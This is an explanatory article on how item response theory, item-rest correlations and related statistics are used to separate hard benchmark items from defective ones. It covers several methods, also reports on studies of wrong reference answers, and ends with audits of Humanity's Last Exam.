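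## Item difficulty and discrimination: telling hard items from broken ones

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show which models got which items right. That pattern can help show whether an item is sound. If an item is hard because it requires a lot of the intended capability, the models that solve it should mostly be strong ones. If its reference answer is wrong, we have no reason to expect this pattern, and strong models may even do worse than weak ones.

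### Six models and four items

Evaluators record the pattern in a response matrix, a table of models by items in which 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this invented example, six models run from A, the strongest, to F, the weakest:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
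| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportion correct | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Correlation with ability rank | +0.83 | −0.83 | 0 | undefined |

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the proportion correct, which is the share of models that got it right. The first three items are equally hard by that measure, but the top two models solved item 1, the bottom two solved item 2, and the second- and fifth-ranked models solved item 3.

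A correlation with ability tells them apart. Give the models ranks from 1 for F to 6 for A, so that the mean rank is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.71. If p is the proportion correct and M is the mean rank of the models that solved the item, the correlation is:

r = (M − 3.5) / 1.71 × √(p / (1 − p))

The two models that solved item 1 have a mean rank of 5.5, which gives a correlation of +0.83. For item 2, the mean rank is 1.5 and the correlation is −0.83. For item 3, the mean rank is 3.5 and the correlation is 0. Every model got the same result on item 4, so its correlation with ability is undefined.

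Difficulty alone can't distinguish a hard but sound item from a broken one. Item 1 behaves as a hard, sound item should. Item 2 probably has a wrong reference answer that happens to match a beginner's mistake. Item 3 could be ambiguous, or it could test something B and E happen to be good at, such as chess. Item 4 could be excellent or useless.

In practice, evaluators don't have a true ranking of the models, so they use each model's score on the rest of the test. The item-rest correlation is the correlation between the result on one item and the total score on all the others. Evaluators leave the item out of the total because it would otherwise correlate partly with itself, which matters most on short tests.

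*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from 66 models and 567 MMLU items. The success rate on one item rose with the models' scores on the rest of the test (an item-rest correlation of 0.84). Two other items had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

Six models are far too few to judge a single item. There are 15 ways to pick two models out of six, so if two models solved an item by luck, they would be the top two one time in 15. Among 300 such items, about 20 would look like item 1 and another 20 like item 2. With 66 models, a correlation whose true value is zero varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.12. A correlation of 0.84 is then very unlikely to be luck, but one of 0.1 might well be.

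Fixed cut-offs for discrimination are risky on very hard tests. *Item Discrimination Indices*, a short guide, describes an index that subtracts the success rate of a low-scoring group from that of a high-scoring group. When each group contains 27% of the test takers, an old rule of thumb treats a value below 0.2 as low. Suppose that the best five of 100 models solve an item and the other 95 fail. The item perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, but its index is only 5/27, or 0.19. An evaluator who applied the rule would throw out every item that five or fewer of the models solve.

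Screening items against a model can also distort item-rest correlations. If the builders of the example test had dropped every item that model A solved, they would have removed item 1 and kept items 2 and 3. Model A would then score zero on the remaining items and look like the weakest of the six models. Item-rest correlations are therefore safer when they come from models that weren't used to choose the items.

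The correlation also depends on who takes the test. Tristan Lopez, of the Mexican testing organisation CENEVAL, points out that discrimination indices are low when the sample of test takers is narrow or poorly matched to the items' difficulty. If only models C and D had taken the test, the correlations for all four items would have been undefined.

### From correlations to curves

Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the properties of an item from the particular group of models that took the test. It gives each item a curve that relates a model's ability to its chance of success. In the two-parameter form the curve is:

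P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer and θ is the model's ability. The difficulty *b* is the value of θ at which P is 50%, and the discrimination *a* sets how steeply P rises around that point. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above *b* succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If *a* is 2, those figures become 88% and 12%.

Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so software searches for the values that make the observed response matrix most probable, sometimes with added assumptions about which values are plausible. The scale has no natural unit. It also has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, a study of 114 models, Land and Bikel (2026) held the mean ability close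 to 0 and the standard deviation close to 1. On such a scale, an ability of 0 is about the average of the models tested.

In the two-parameter form, very weak models have almost no chance of success. This is wrong for multiple-choice items, where guessing sometimes works, so the three-parameter form adds a lower limit c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This still implies that a strong enough model always succeeds. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added an upper limit d, which allows for slips by very able test takers. Their results were unexciting. The new parameter improved the fit in only two of four data sets and hardly changed the students' estimated abilities. It is more useful for checking benchmarks, where the aim is to learn about the items and some of the reference answers may be wrong. The full four-parameter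 form is:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b still marks the centre of the curve, but the chance of success there is now halfway between c and d. With c at 0.25 and d at 0.95, it is 60%.

### What a wrong reference answer does to the curve

A wrong answer key can make the measured success rate fall as ability rises. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option item is B, but the key says C. Very weak models choose each option equally often, so they match the key 25% of the time. Very strong models choose B 94% of the time and each of the other options 2% of the time, so they match the key only 2% of the time.

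The four-parameter form can describe this with c at 0.25 and d at 0.02, which makes the curve slope downwards. Software for the two-parameter form often requires a to be positive, which rules out a downward slope. The strong models' failures then lead to a fit with a nearly flat curve, a very high difficulty, or both. Anyone who looked only at b could mistake the item for a hard one.

| Parameter | What it describes | Usual effect of a wrong reference answer |
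|---|---|---|
| b, difficulty | where the curve is centred on the ability scale | rises if there is no d to account for strong models' failures |
| a, discrimination | how steeply the curve rises | falls towards zero, or below it if the software allows |
| c, lower limit | the success rate of very weak models | stays near chance, or rises if the wrong answer is a tempting one |
| d, upper limit | the success rate of very strong models | falls, often close to zero |

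When an open-answer item has a wrong reference answer, weak models rarely match it by luck. Unless that answer is a common mistake, every model fails and the item looks like item 4 in the example.

A low d is a reason to inspect an item, and several research teams have used it or related statistics to find defects. But a low d doesn't prove that the reference answer is wrong. Land and Bikel note that the item may also be ambiguous or too difficult for the best models in the study. These explanations are especially hard to separate on a benchmark with low scores, as two invented items show. Both have a = 1 and c = 0. The first is sound and very hard, with b = 4 and d = 1. The second is flawed, with b = 2.2 and d = 0.2, so even a perfect model would get credit only a fifth of the time.

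| Ability | Success on the hard item | Success on the flawed item |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 73% | 19% |

If today's models have abilities between −2 and 1, it would take tens of thousands of them to tell the two items apart, but probably only a handful of models with an ability of 5. According to Winsteps' *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, a help page for IRT software, estimates of the curve's upper and lower limits may be poor where data are sparse, and many analysts assume a value instead of estimating one.

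Estimates of d can mislead even with many models. Land and Bikel show an item with a wrong reference answer for which their software estimated d at 0.73, because its search had stopped at a local optimum. When they restarted the search from a downward-sloping curve, it found the better solution.

### How much an item tells about ability

Fisher information measures how precisely a result on an item pins down a model's ability. In the two-parameter form the derivation is short. Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the result is:

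x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)

The curve's slope with respect to ability is aP(1 − P), and the derivative of the log-likelihood therefore simplifies to a(x − P). This is how hard a single result pulls the ability estimate up or down. An unexpected success on a difficult item pulls hard, while an expected failure hardly pulls at all. Fisher information is the variance of that pull. Since the variance of x is P(1 − P), the information is:

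I = a²P(1 − P)

For a given a, this is greatest at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. At a success rate of 2% it is 0.0196a², or about one thirteenth as much. If items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. The next table shows how many items with a = 1 it takes to reach a standard error of 0.2:

| Success rate on each item | Information per item | Items needed |
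|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.1600 | 156 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 278 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The formula gives the same result for a 2% success rate as for a 98% one, which limits the headroom argument for hard benchmarks. Replacing items that a model gets right 98% of the time with items it gets right half the time makes the test much more precise for that model. If the builders then switch to items it gets right only 2% of the time, they lose all of that added precision, although they leave room to measure later models.

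How much information a 10% score gives about a model depends on the model's chance of solving each item. If it has a 10% chance on every item, each item gives 36% of the maximum information. If it is certain to solve a tenth of the items and certain to fail the rest, its expected score is the same, but the items give almost no information about it.

Guessing makes very hard items still less informative, because a right answer may be luck. For a model with a 2% chance of answering an open-answer item with a = 1 correctly, turning the item into a four-option question with c = 0.25 and the same a and b cuts the information by a further factor of about 18. A low upper limit, d, also reduces information. With d = 0.2 and c = 0, an item never gives more than about an eighth of the information that a sound item with the same a can give.

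An item with high discrimination (a) is most informative over a narrow range of ability. Because information depends on the square of a, an item with a = 4 gives 16 times as much information as one with a = 1 when ability matches the difficulty of both items. Two units away, it gives about a twentieth as much as the item with a = 1. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination separated weak models from strong ones but gave the strong ones practically identical scores. Choosing 1,000 items by Fisher information instead gave a ranking of the strong models whose agreement with human preferences was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.24 for the full set of items.

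The best items therefore differ from model to model. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model improving during training and found that the most informative items in one benchmark shifted from very easy to very difficult. They propose choosing each new item based on the model's results so far, as some computerised school tests do.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, calculated the share of items that give almost no information at different levels of ability, using 12 models and 29,309 items from the *Lost in Benchmarks?* data. The share was 70% at the ability of the weakest model, 21% at the 25th percentile of ability, and 88% at the ability of the strongest model. These figures treat each item's estimated difficulty as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those estimates cut the share to 9% for the weakest model and 7% for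 the strongest, so the high figures are partly due to overconfident estimates.

### What the method assumes

The formulas above use a single number for each model's ability, so they assume that one main ability drives success on all the items. This approximation seems workable for many benchmarks, and Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities per benchmark than with one. But a single ability can predict scores well and still hide real differences. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also includes an analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which found four dimensions behind the models' results. They appeared to correspond to quantitative problem-solving, recall, conceptual understanding and applied judgement. An item that depends on a minor dimension can have a low item-rest correlation without being defective.

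The second assumption is local independence. *A visual guide to item response theory* (Partchev, 2004) explains that results on different items may correlate strongly across a mixed group of test takers but should not correlate among test takers of equal ability. Items that depend on the same insight violate this assumption, and the seven conjectures about Sidon sets in FrontierMath Erdős might do so.

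Models can also be too alike. Two versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds little. Land and Bikel therefore chose models so that no two had results that correlated at 0.8 or above. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that running one model many times can reduce the noise in its results but doesn't create new independent test takers.

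The third requirement is enough models with a wide enough range of ability. A benchmark may have thousands of items but results from only a few dozen models, whereas large school tests have far more test takers than items. A full four-parameter fit to Land and Bikel's data would have required estimating about 80,000 parameters, so they estimated the models' abilities first, with a simpler curve, and then fitted each item separately. With only 12 models, Mandujano Reyes could confidently say which was better in just two of the 66 pairs. The range matters because a group of only strong models may solve most of the easier items, or a group of only weak models may fail most of the harder ones, so results on those items vary little.

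### Items that nobody solves

These methods fail on the items that matter most for interpreting a very low score. Suppose six models have abilities spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and all of them fail an item with a = 1. The chance of all six failing is 64% if the item's difficulty is 3, 94% if it is 5, and 99.96% if it is 10. Raising the difficulty always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate of it. An impossible item, with both limits at zero, fits perfectly whatever its difficulty and discrimination. The data therefore can't identify any of the parameters separately.

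de Ayala (2022), in *Appendices A–G for The Theory and Practice of Item Response Theory*, describes the same problem for a test taker who gets everything right or everything wrong. The software keeps moving the ability estimate outwards because no finite value fits best.

Software often reports a number for such items anyway, because the analyst has limited the parameters or specified plausible values in advance. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no model solved. Nothing in the data distinguishes an item slightly too hard for the best model from one that no model will ever solve. They recommend updating the estimates as results from stronger models come in. Land and Bikel removed the items on which every generative model gave the same answer, about 8% of the total, before fitting their curves. Most of these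 were items that all the models got right. Land and Bikel separately analysed the ones that all the models got wrong.

On a very hard benchmark, nearly all the items can be ones that every model fails. In the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, all five models failed 66 of the 68 conjectures, so the item-rest correlation was undefined for 97% of the items. The other two conjectures each had a correlation of exactly +1, because GPT-6 Astra solved both and no other model solved either, and scores on the rest of the test differed only by the other conjecture. If each of the two had been solved by one model chosen at random, the same model would have solved both one time in five, so the correlations are weak evidence that the two conjectures are sound.

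Until a stronger model or a human expert solves some of these items, evaluators have to judge them by checking the reference answers and the grading.

### What high discrimination does not show

A high item-rest correlation means that an item tracks whatever the rest of the test measures, which may not be the intended capability. *Undesirable Item Discrimination* (Masters, 1993) describes a clear case. John de Jong was building listening tests for Dutch students learning foreign languages, and also tried them on native speakers. One item, a conversation about German politics, separated the two groups very sharply in the native speakers' favor, partly because young Germans know more about German politics. De Jong deleted it. In another test, he deleted an item that discriminated unusually poorly, after finding that the speaker in the recording contradicted himself.

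*Item discrimination* (1988), Masters's fuller paper on the problem, attributes such cases to a second, unwanted ability that correlates with the intended one. Examples include familiarity with taking tests and greater opportunity to learn the material. Analysts who treat the most discriminating items as the best will tend to select for these advantages. Larger and newer AI models may be better at several things at once, including following formatting instructions and handling long inputs, so an item that mainly tests one of these skills could discriminate very well in a test of scientific reasoning.

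An entire test can have this fault. bAbI Task 15 is a set of short puzzles meant to measure basic deduction, and every answer is one of four animals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped the puzzles by how models did on them, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, and results on puzzles with the same answer could correlate for that reason alone.

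If most of a test's items share a fault, item-rest correlations can make the sound items look faulty. For example, the grader for a 100-item physics test might wrongly reject any answer without a unit on 80 of the items, while the other 20 are sound. A model's score then depends mostly on whether it writes units. The 80 faulty items correlate with one another, so they have high item-rest correlations. The 20 sound items have low ones, unless the models that write units are also better at physics. An evaluator who removed the items with the lowest correlations would remove the sound ones.

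## Finding defective items from the pattern of answers

Having experts check every item is slow and, in specialist subjects, expensive. Evaluators can save much of that work by using the response matrix to rank items by how likely they seem to be defective, so that experts can check the most suspicious ones first. This works best when many models have taken the test and the strong ones answer most items correctly. A new benchmark with a low top score rarely meets either condition.

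### Items that correlate negatively with the others

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. That makes sense if one ability drives success on all the items, in which case no two items should correlate negatively. Let X₁ and X₂ be the results on two items (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and let P₁ and P₂ be the chances of success, which depend on a model's ability. Then:

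Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(P₁, P₂) + the average covariance of X₁ and X₂ among models of equal ability

Local independence makes the last term zero. Cov(P₁, P₂) can't be negative, because P₁ and P₂ both rise with ability. An item that correlates negatively with many others therefore breaks one of these two assumptions, and a wrong reference answer is a common reason.

Truong and colleagues tested three statistics based on this idea:

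- The item-total correlation is the item-rest correlation with the item itself left in the total.
- The scalability coefficient adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- The average tetrachoric correlation treats each result as a hidden continuous score that either passed a threshold or didn't. It estimates how the hidden scores correlate for each pair of items, then averages over the pairs.

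They first tested the three statistics on GSM8K, using results from 90 models. They compared the flagged items with the 88 of 997 that Vendrow and colleagues had already marked as invalid. All three statistics found the known invalid items faster than simpler measures of disagreement among models did. None found them all, and each missed some that another found.

Truong and colleagues then used tetrachoric correlation to rank the items in each of nine benchmarks and gave reviewers the 50 most suspicious from each. The reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 42 of the 50 items (84%) per benchmark. In one item from a Thai exam, text-recognition software had probably misread the Thai numeral 7 as a 3, which removed the correct option.

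On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid items that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Many GSM8K failures came from the grader, which accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00" on a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars. People inspected the first 100 GSM8K items and judged about 30 invalid, and about 28 of those had grading problems.

The definition of an invalid item affects how impressive a confirmation rate is. A random sample of 50 GSM8K items would contain four or five invalid ones (8–10%) if only bad questions and wrong reference answers counted, but about 15 (30%) if grading problems counted too. A confirmation rate of 84% is well above both, but a rate of 35% would be much better than chance under the narrow definition and hardly better under the broad one.

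### Comparing two curves for the same item

Land and Bikel looked more directly for wrong reference answers in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks that 114 models had taken. Some items are ordinary multiple-choice questions. Others come from preference benchmarks, in which the model picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt and the reference answer is the response the builders labelled best.

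Their method fits two curves to each item. One assumes that strong enough models end up agreeing with the reference answer, and the other assumes that they end up rejecting it:

1. Estimate each model's ability. Land and Bikel used the 16,300 items whose results correlated above 0.2 with scores on the rest of the same subset, which kept most of the suspicious items out of this step. They then held the abilities fixed.
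2. Fit the item's curve with its upper limit set to 1, so that a strong enough model always matches the reference answer.
3. Fit it again with the upper limit set to 0, so that a strong enough model never does.
4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the observed results under each curve, averaged over the models, and subtract the value for a limit of 1 from the value for a limit of 0.
5. Review the items in order, starting with the largest difference. A positive difference means that the results look more like those of an item with a wrong reference answer.

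Suppose that ten equally weak models and ten equally strong ones take a test with these two items:

| | Weak models right | Strong models right | Log-likelihood, limit 1 | Log-likelihood, limit 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −0.34 | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| Item B | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | −0.50 | −0.34 | +0.16 |

On item B, a curve with an upper limit of 1 can't fall as ability rises, so its best fit is flat at the overall success rate of 20%. This gives an average log-likelihood of (4 ln 0.2 + 16 ln 0.8)/20, or −0.50. A curve with an upper limit of 0 can drop from 40% for the weak models to almost 0% for the strong ones, which gives (4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6)/20, or −0.34. The two items have the same success rate, but only item B goes near the top of the review list.

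Land and Bikel found that 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items had wrong reference answers, leaving aside items where the choice was a matter of taste. Of the 874 items with a positive difference, about 81% were either mislabelled or matters of taste, compared with 3% of the other items. In one flagged question, from GSM8K, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the problem is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The reference answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.

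A much simpler method did nearly as well. It ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models rejected the reference answer, and 91.5% of the top 200 items were mislabelled. A team without IRT software can therefore get most of the benefit by reading the items that its best models fail, as long as those models pass most of the others.

### Fewer models and harder items

To see how much the method depends on the number of models, Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller groups and measured precision in the top 100:

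| Method | 7 models | 15 models | 29 models | 57 models | 114 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves | 71% | 85% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest | 75% | 85% | 86% | 88% | 89% |

These figures are probably optimistic for a new benchmark. Land and Bikel formed the smaller groups by taking every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model in order of ability, so even those groups ranged from weak models to strong ones. Builders of a new test often run only a few frontier models, whose abilities are much closer together. Land and Bikel also searched about 19,000 items, which included hundreds of defective ones. On a benchmark of 300 items with 30 defects, even a perfect method can't exceed 30% precision in the top 100.

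Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and updating the group every quarter. This is sensible for an established benchmark, but on a very hard one, most of those models would fail nearly everything and add little information.

If every model fails an item, both curves fit the results perfectly, so the difference is zero and gives no information about the item. A single success adds little. When only one of the 20 models in the example solves an item, the difference is +0.04 if that model is weak and −0.04 if it is strong, so one lucky guess can determine the sign.

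Land and Bikel therefore read the 27 items that all the generative models got wrong, instead of fitting curves to them. By their descriptions, 22 had wrong reference answers and five were matters of taste, so none was just hard. In one case, the prompt asked for a solution in Java, but the response marked as better described a method in one sentence and included no code.

All 27 items came from preference benchmarks, and 25 of them offered only two responses. Models with no idea which response was better would still pick the reference about half the time, so when all 108 reject it, something must be steering them away. On a hard benchmark with open answers, models that have no idea simply fail, so failure by all five models is no reason to suspect the 66 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures.

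### When strong models share a mistake

The methods so far assume that stronger models are more likely to be right about each item, which isn't always true. Land and Bikel treated the GPQA Diamond reference answers as correct, because experts had vetted them and nobody without the expertise could reliably overrule them. Six of the 165 GPQA items in the analysis still had positive differences. Usually, weak models seemed to guess on these items while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong reference answer produces the same pattern, so some of the six reference answers could be wrong.

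Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the items, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. If the reference answers were all correct, an evaluator who changed them to match the majority would have made about one in six wrong.

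*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions with three wrong options, where random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models' errors coincided much more often, especially when the models were accurate. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern and make methods that rely on strong models' agreement less reliable. Wrong reference answers would also produce it, because two accurate models that both find the true answer would count as making the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists both shared misconceptions and flawed items as possible explanations for errors that models from different companies had in common. Its sample had only 46 GPQA items, six of which all four models got wrong.

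Land and Bikel's precision figures have a related weakness, because they used a strong model, GPT-5.4, to decide which items were mislabelled. For each item, they gave it up to three other models' arguments for the reference answer and up to three for the main alternative. If strong models make the same mistake on an item, GPT-5.4 may make it too and confirm a false alarm. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it left precision in the top 100 at 98%, but this doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the strong models.

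Most reassuringly, Land and Bikel also read every item outside GPQA with a difference above 0.05. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many errors accurately but sometimes favoured the reference when the choice was a matter of taste. People can review grade-school maths this way, but research-level questions are much harder to review, and a judge model's mistakes on them are also harder to notice.

### Negative correlations without a defect

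Items can also correlate negatively when nothing is wrong with them. Truong and colleagues' derivation implies that if two items each depend on a single, different ability, the items' covariance has roughly the same sign as the covariance between those abilities across models.

A test might have 90 items on programming and ten on poetry. If the companies that concentrate on programming neglect poetry, the models that do best overall will tend to do worst on the poetry items. All ten will look suspicious, even if a literature professor would approve every one.

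When the abilities rise and fall together, and more of each helps on every item, correlations stay positive. These conditions often hold approximately for language models, since larger and newer models tend to be better at most things. The risk is greatest on tests that deliberately mix unrelated skills. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) recommends analysing such tests one topic at a time.

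### What the newer methods add

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue also proposed a new scalability coefficient. For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in one result a non-decreasing function of the other can explain, with a sign for the direction of the relationship. An item's score is the average over all its pairs. Unlike the two-curve method, the coefficient also works for items with partial credit, and it takes only seconds to compute.

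Hardy and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen defective item above a randomly chosen sound one, where 50% is no better than chance. On high-school maths questions, the new coefficient scored 91%, compared with 79% for the ordinary item-rest correlation. On GSM8K and a set of five MMLU subjects, the two were within a percentage point of each other. The coefficient remained among the best methods in repeated tests with 50 models and 200 items. However, some of the defects had been found with Truong and colleagues' correlation method, so the comparison may favour similar statistics.

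Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used repeated answers instead of a large group of models. They ranked six models by overall performance and had each answer every item 20 times. If a weak model solves an item 15 times out of 20 and a stronger one only three times, the difference is unlikely to be luck. They flagged an item when reversals as large as those observed would occur at most about 5% of the time if stronger models were never less likely to solve it than weaker ones. The method also estimates the point in the ranking where models begin to solve an item, which helps builders judge whether the item suits the models they want to compare.

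Across three sets of models, the share of flagged items was 48% to 58% on GPQA, 4% to 8% on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 4% to 28% on GSM8K. The 5% threshold could flag around one sound item in twenty, so the flags on MATH may be mostly due to chance. GPQA's high share is more likely due to wrong options that mislead some of the better models more than the weaker ones, since half its items are unlikely to be defective.

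Hu and colleagues don't treat a flag as a confirmed defect. When they inspected some flagged items, they found wrong reference answers, duplicate options and a bug in their own software for extracting MATH answers. Repetition doesn't replace a wide range of models. Cutting the six models to three, while keeping the weakest and the strongest, changed 5% to 34% of the decisions about which items to review.

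Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns across groups of items by analysing 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their software places models and items on a map so that, for a given overall ability and item difficulty, a model is more likely to solve items near it. In several tasks, items with the same correct answer clustered together.

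The Web of Lies task has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One model got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while another did the opposite. These scores of about 50% clearly don't measure reasoning, even though each item might look fine to an expert.

Such patterns can change rankings a lot. Two models in the study had total scores that differed by only 14 correct answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which option was correct, one model fell from 396th to 814th and the other rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted rankings aren't necessarily better. In a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment reduced agreement with a ranking based on the text of the options instead of their letters.

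One unusual model can also create much of a pattern. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern among 24 models, after overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, but this pattern depended on a single weak model, Llama-3.2-1B. Repeating an analysis with each model left out in turn is therefore a useful check.

### Publishing item-level results

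Outsiders can use these methods only if someone publishes the results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that this should be the default, because an average score hides defective items and evaluators already produce item-level results to calculate it. The paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, to show that publishing such data is practical. It also reports that some MMLU-Pro items did a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones, even though experts had reviewed the benchmark.

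The data are sparsest where they would be most useful. For HLE, the benchmark by Phan and colleagues, a database on a Stanford University website has results for 1,792 items and 19 systems, one of them an ensemble. Only 39% of the item-system pairs have a result, so the average item has about seven. Land and Bikel's test reached a precision of 71% with seven models, but it had every model's result on nearly every item.

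The main objection to publishing is that it can leak test content. If questions and answers end up in training data, later models may score well from memory. This concern is reasonable. The HLE database withholds its questions but displays reference answers and model responses, and some responses repeat much of the question, in one case including a line of computer code.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can filter known items out of their training data, and that builders can keep some items private, restrict access or delay publication. Item-level results can also help expose leaks. Land and Bikel's method flagged some reference answers on preference benchmarks as wrong. They found that one reward model, which scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of those answers, while similar models agreed with 38%. The model may have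 seen the labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks.

Much of the benefit doesn't require publishing any content. The correlation statistics and the two-curve method need only a table of ones and zeros with item numbers, which reveals almost nothing about the questions. Outsiders could analyze that table and send the numbers of suspicious items to the benchmark's owners, who can read the items and check the reference answers.

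## Checking the reference answers

To check a reference answer, a qualified person has to solve the item again or compare the answer with published evidence. This can take hours per item on the hardest benchmarks, so builders are tempted to skimp on it. But hard benchmarks often need these checks most, because keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of faulty questions.

### How screening concentrates errors

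Suppose experts write 1,000 draft questions, of which 50 (5%) are defective. The builders try all of them on current models and keep the ones the models fail. Models rarely match a wrong reference answer, so say they fail 95% of the defective drafts. If they also fail 30% of the sound drafts, the builders keep about 48 defective questions and 285 sound ones. The defective share is then:

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.0475 / 0.3325 ≈ 14%

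A stronger model might fail only 10% of the sound drafts. It would still fail nearly all the defective ones, because being good at chemistry doesn't help a model guess the question writer's mistakes. The builders would keep 95 sound questions and the same 48 defective ones, so about a third of the benchmark would be defective.

The next table gives the result for four screening models of increasing strength. The last column is the share of the defective questions that human reviewers would have to catch afterwards to bring the defect rate back to 5%.

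| Sound drafts the model fails | Sound questions kept | Defective questions kept | Defective share | Defects reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% | 47% |
| 30% | 285 | 48 | 14% | 68% |
| 10% | 95 | 48 | 33% | 89% |
| 5% | 48 | 48 | 50% | 95% |

Builders who screen against better models therefore need better reviewers too, even if the people writing the questions are as careful as before.

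A small share of defective drafts could have become a much larger share of the questions that passed HLE's screening. Of the more than 70,000 attempts to get a question past the screening models, about 13,000 (19%) succeeded. If 5% of the attempts had been defective and the models had failed 95% of those, about 26% of the 13,000 would have been defective. With 3% defective attempts, the share would have been about 15%. These estimates are rough, because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question and human reviewers then cut the 13,000 to 2,500. But they are close to what auditors later found.

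### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then had experts in both fields evaluate the reference answers and the reasoning the question writers had supplied. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the audit at length, reports that FutureHouse found peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicting with the reference answer for 29% of the text-only questions in the two fields.

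FutureHouse gives a 95% interval of ±3.7 points. An interval that narrow would normally require a random sample of nearly 580 questions, almost a quarter of HLE. The 3.7 may therefore be one standard error, which would make the 95% interval about 22% to 36%.

The examples in the audit vary in strength. One question asks which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms have ever been made, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of terrestrial noble gases leave it out. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, while ampules must be used immediately. A third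 asks what adult snakeflies have been seen eating, and the reference answer is nectar. FutureHouse's objection here is weaker, mainly that it couldn't find good evidence for the answer.

FutureHouse blamed HLE's incentives for errors in its reference answers. Contributors had to find questions that models got wrong, but reviewers didn't have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. A contributor whose question keeps getting correct answers can make it either harder or misleading, and a five-minute review often won't reveal which.

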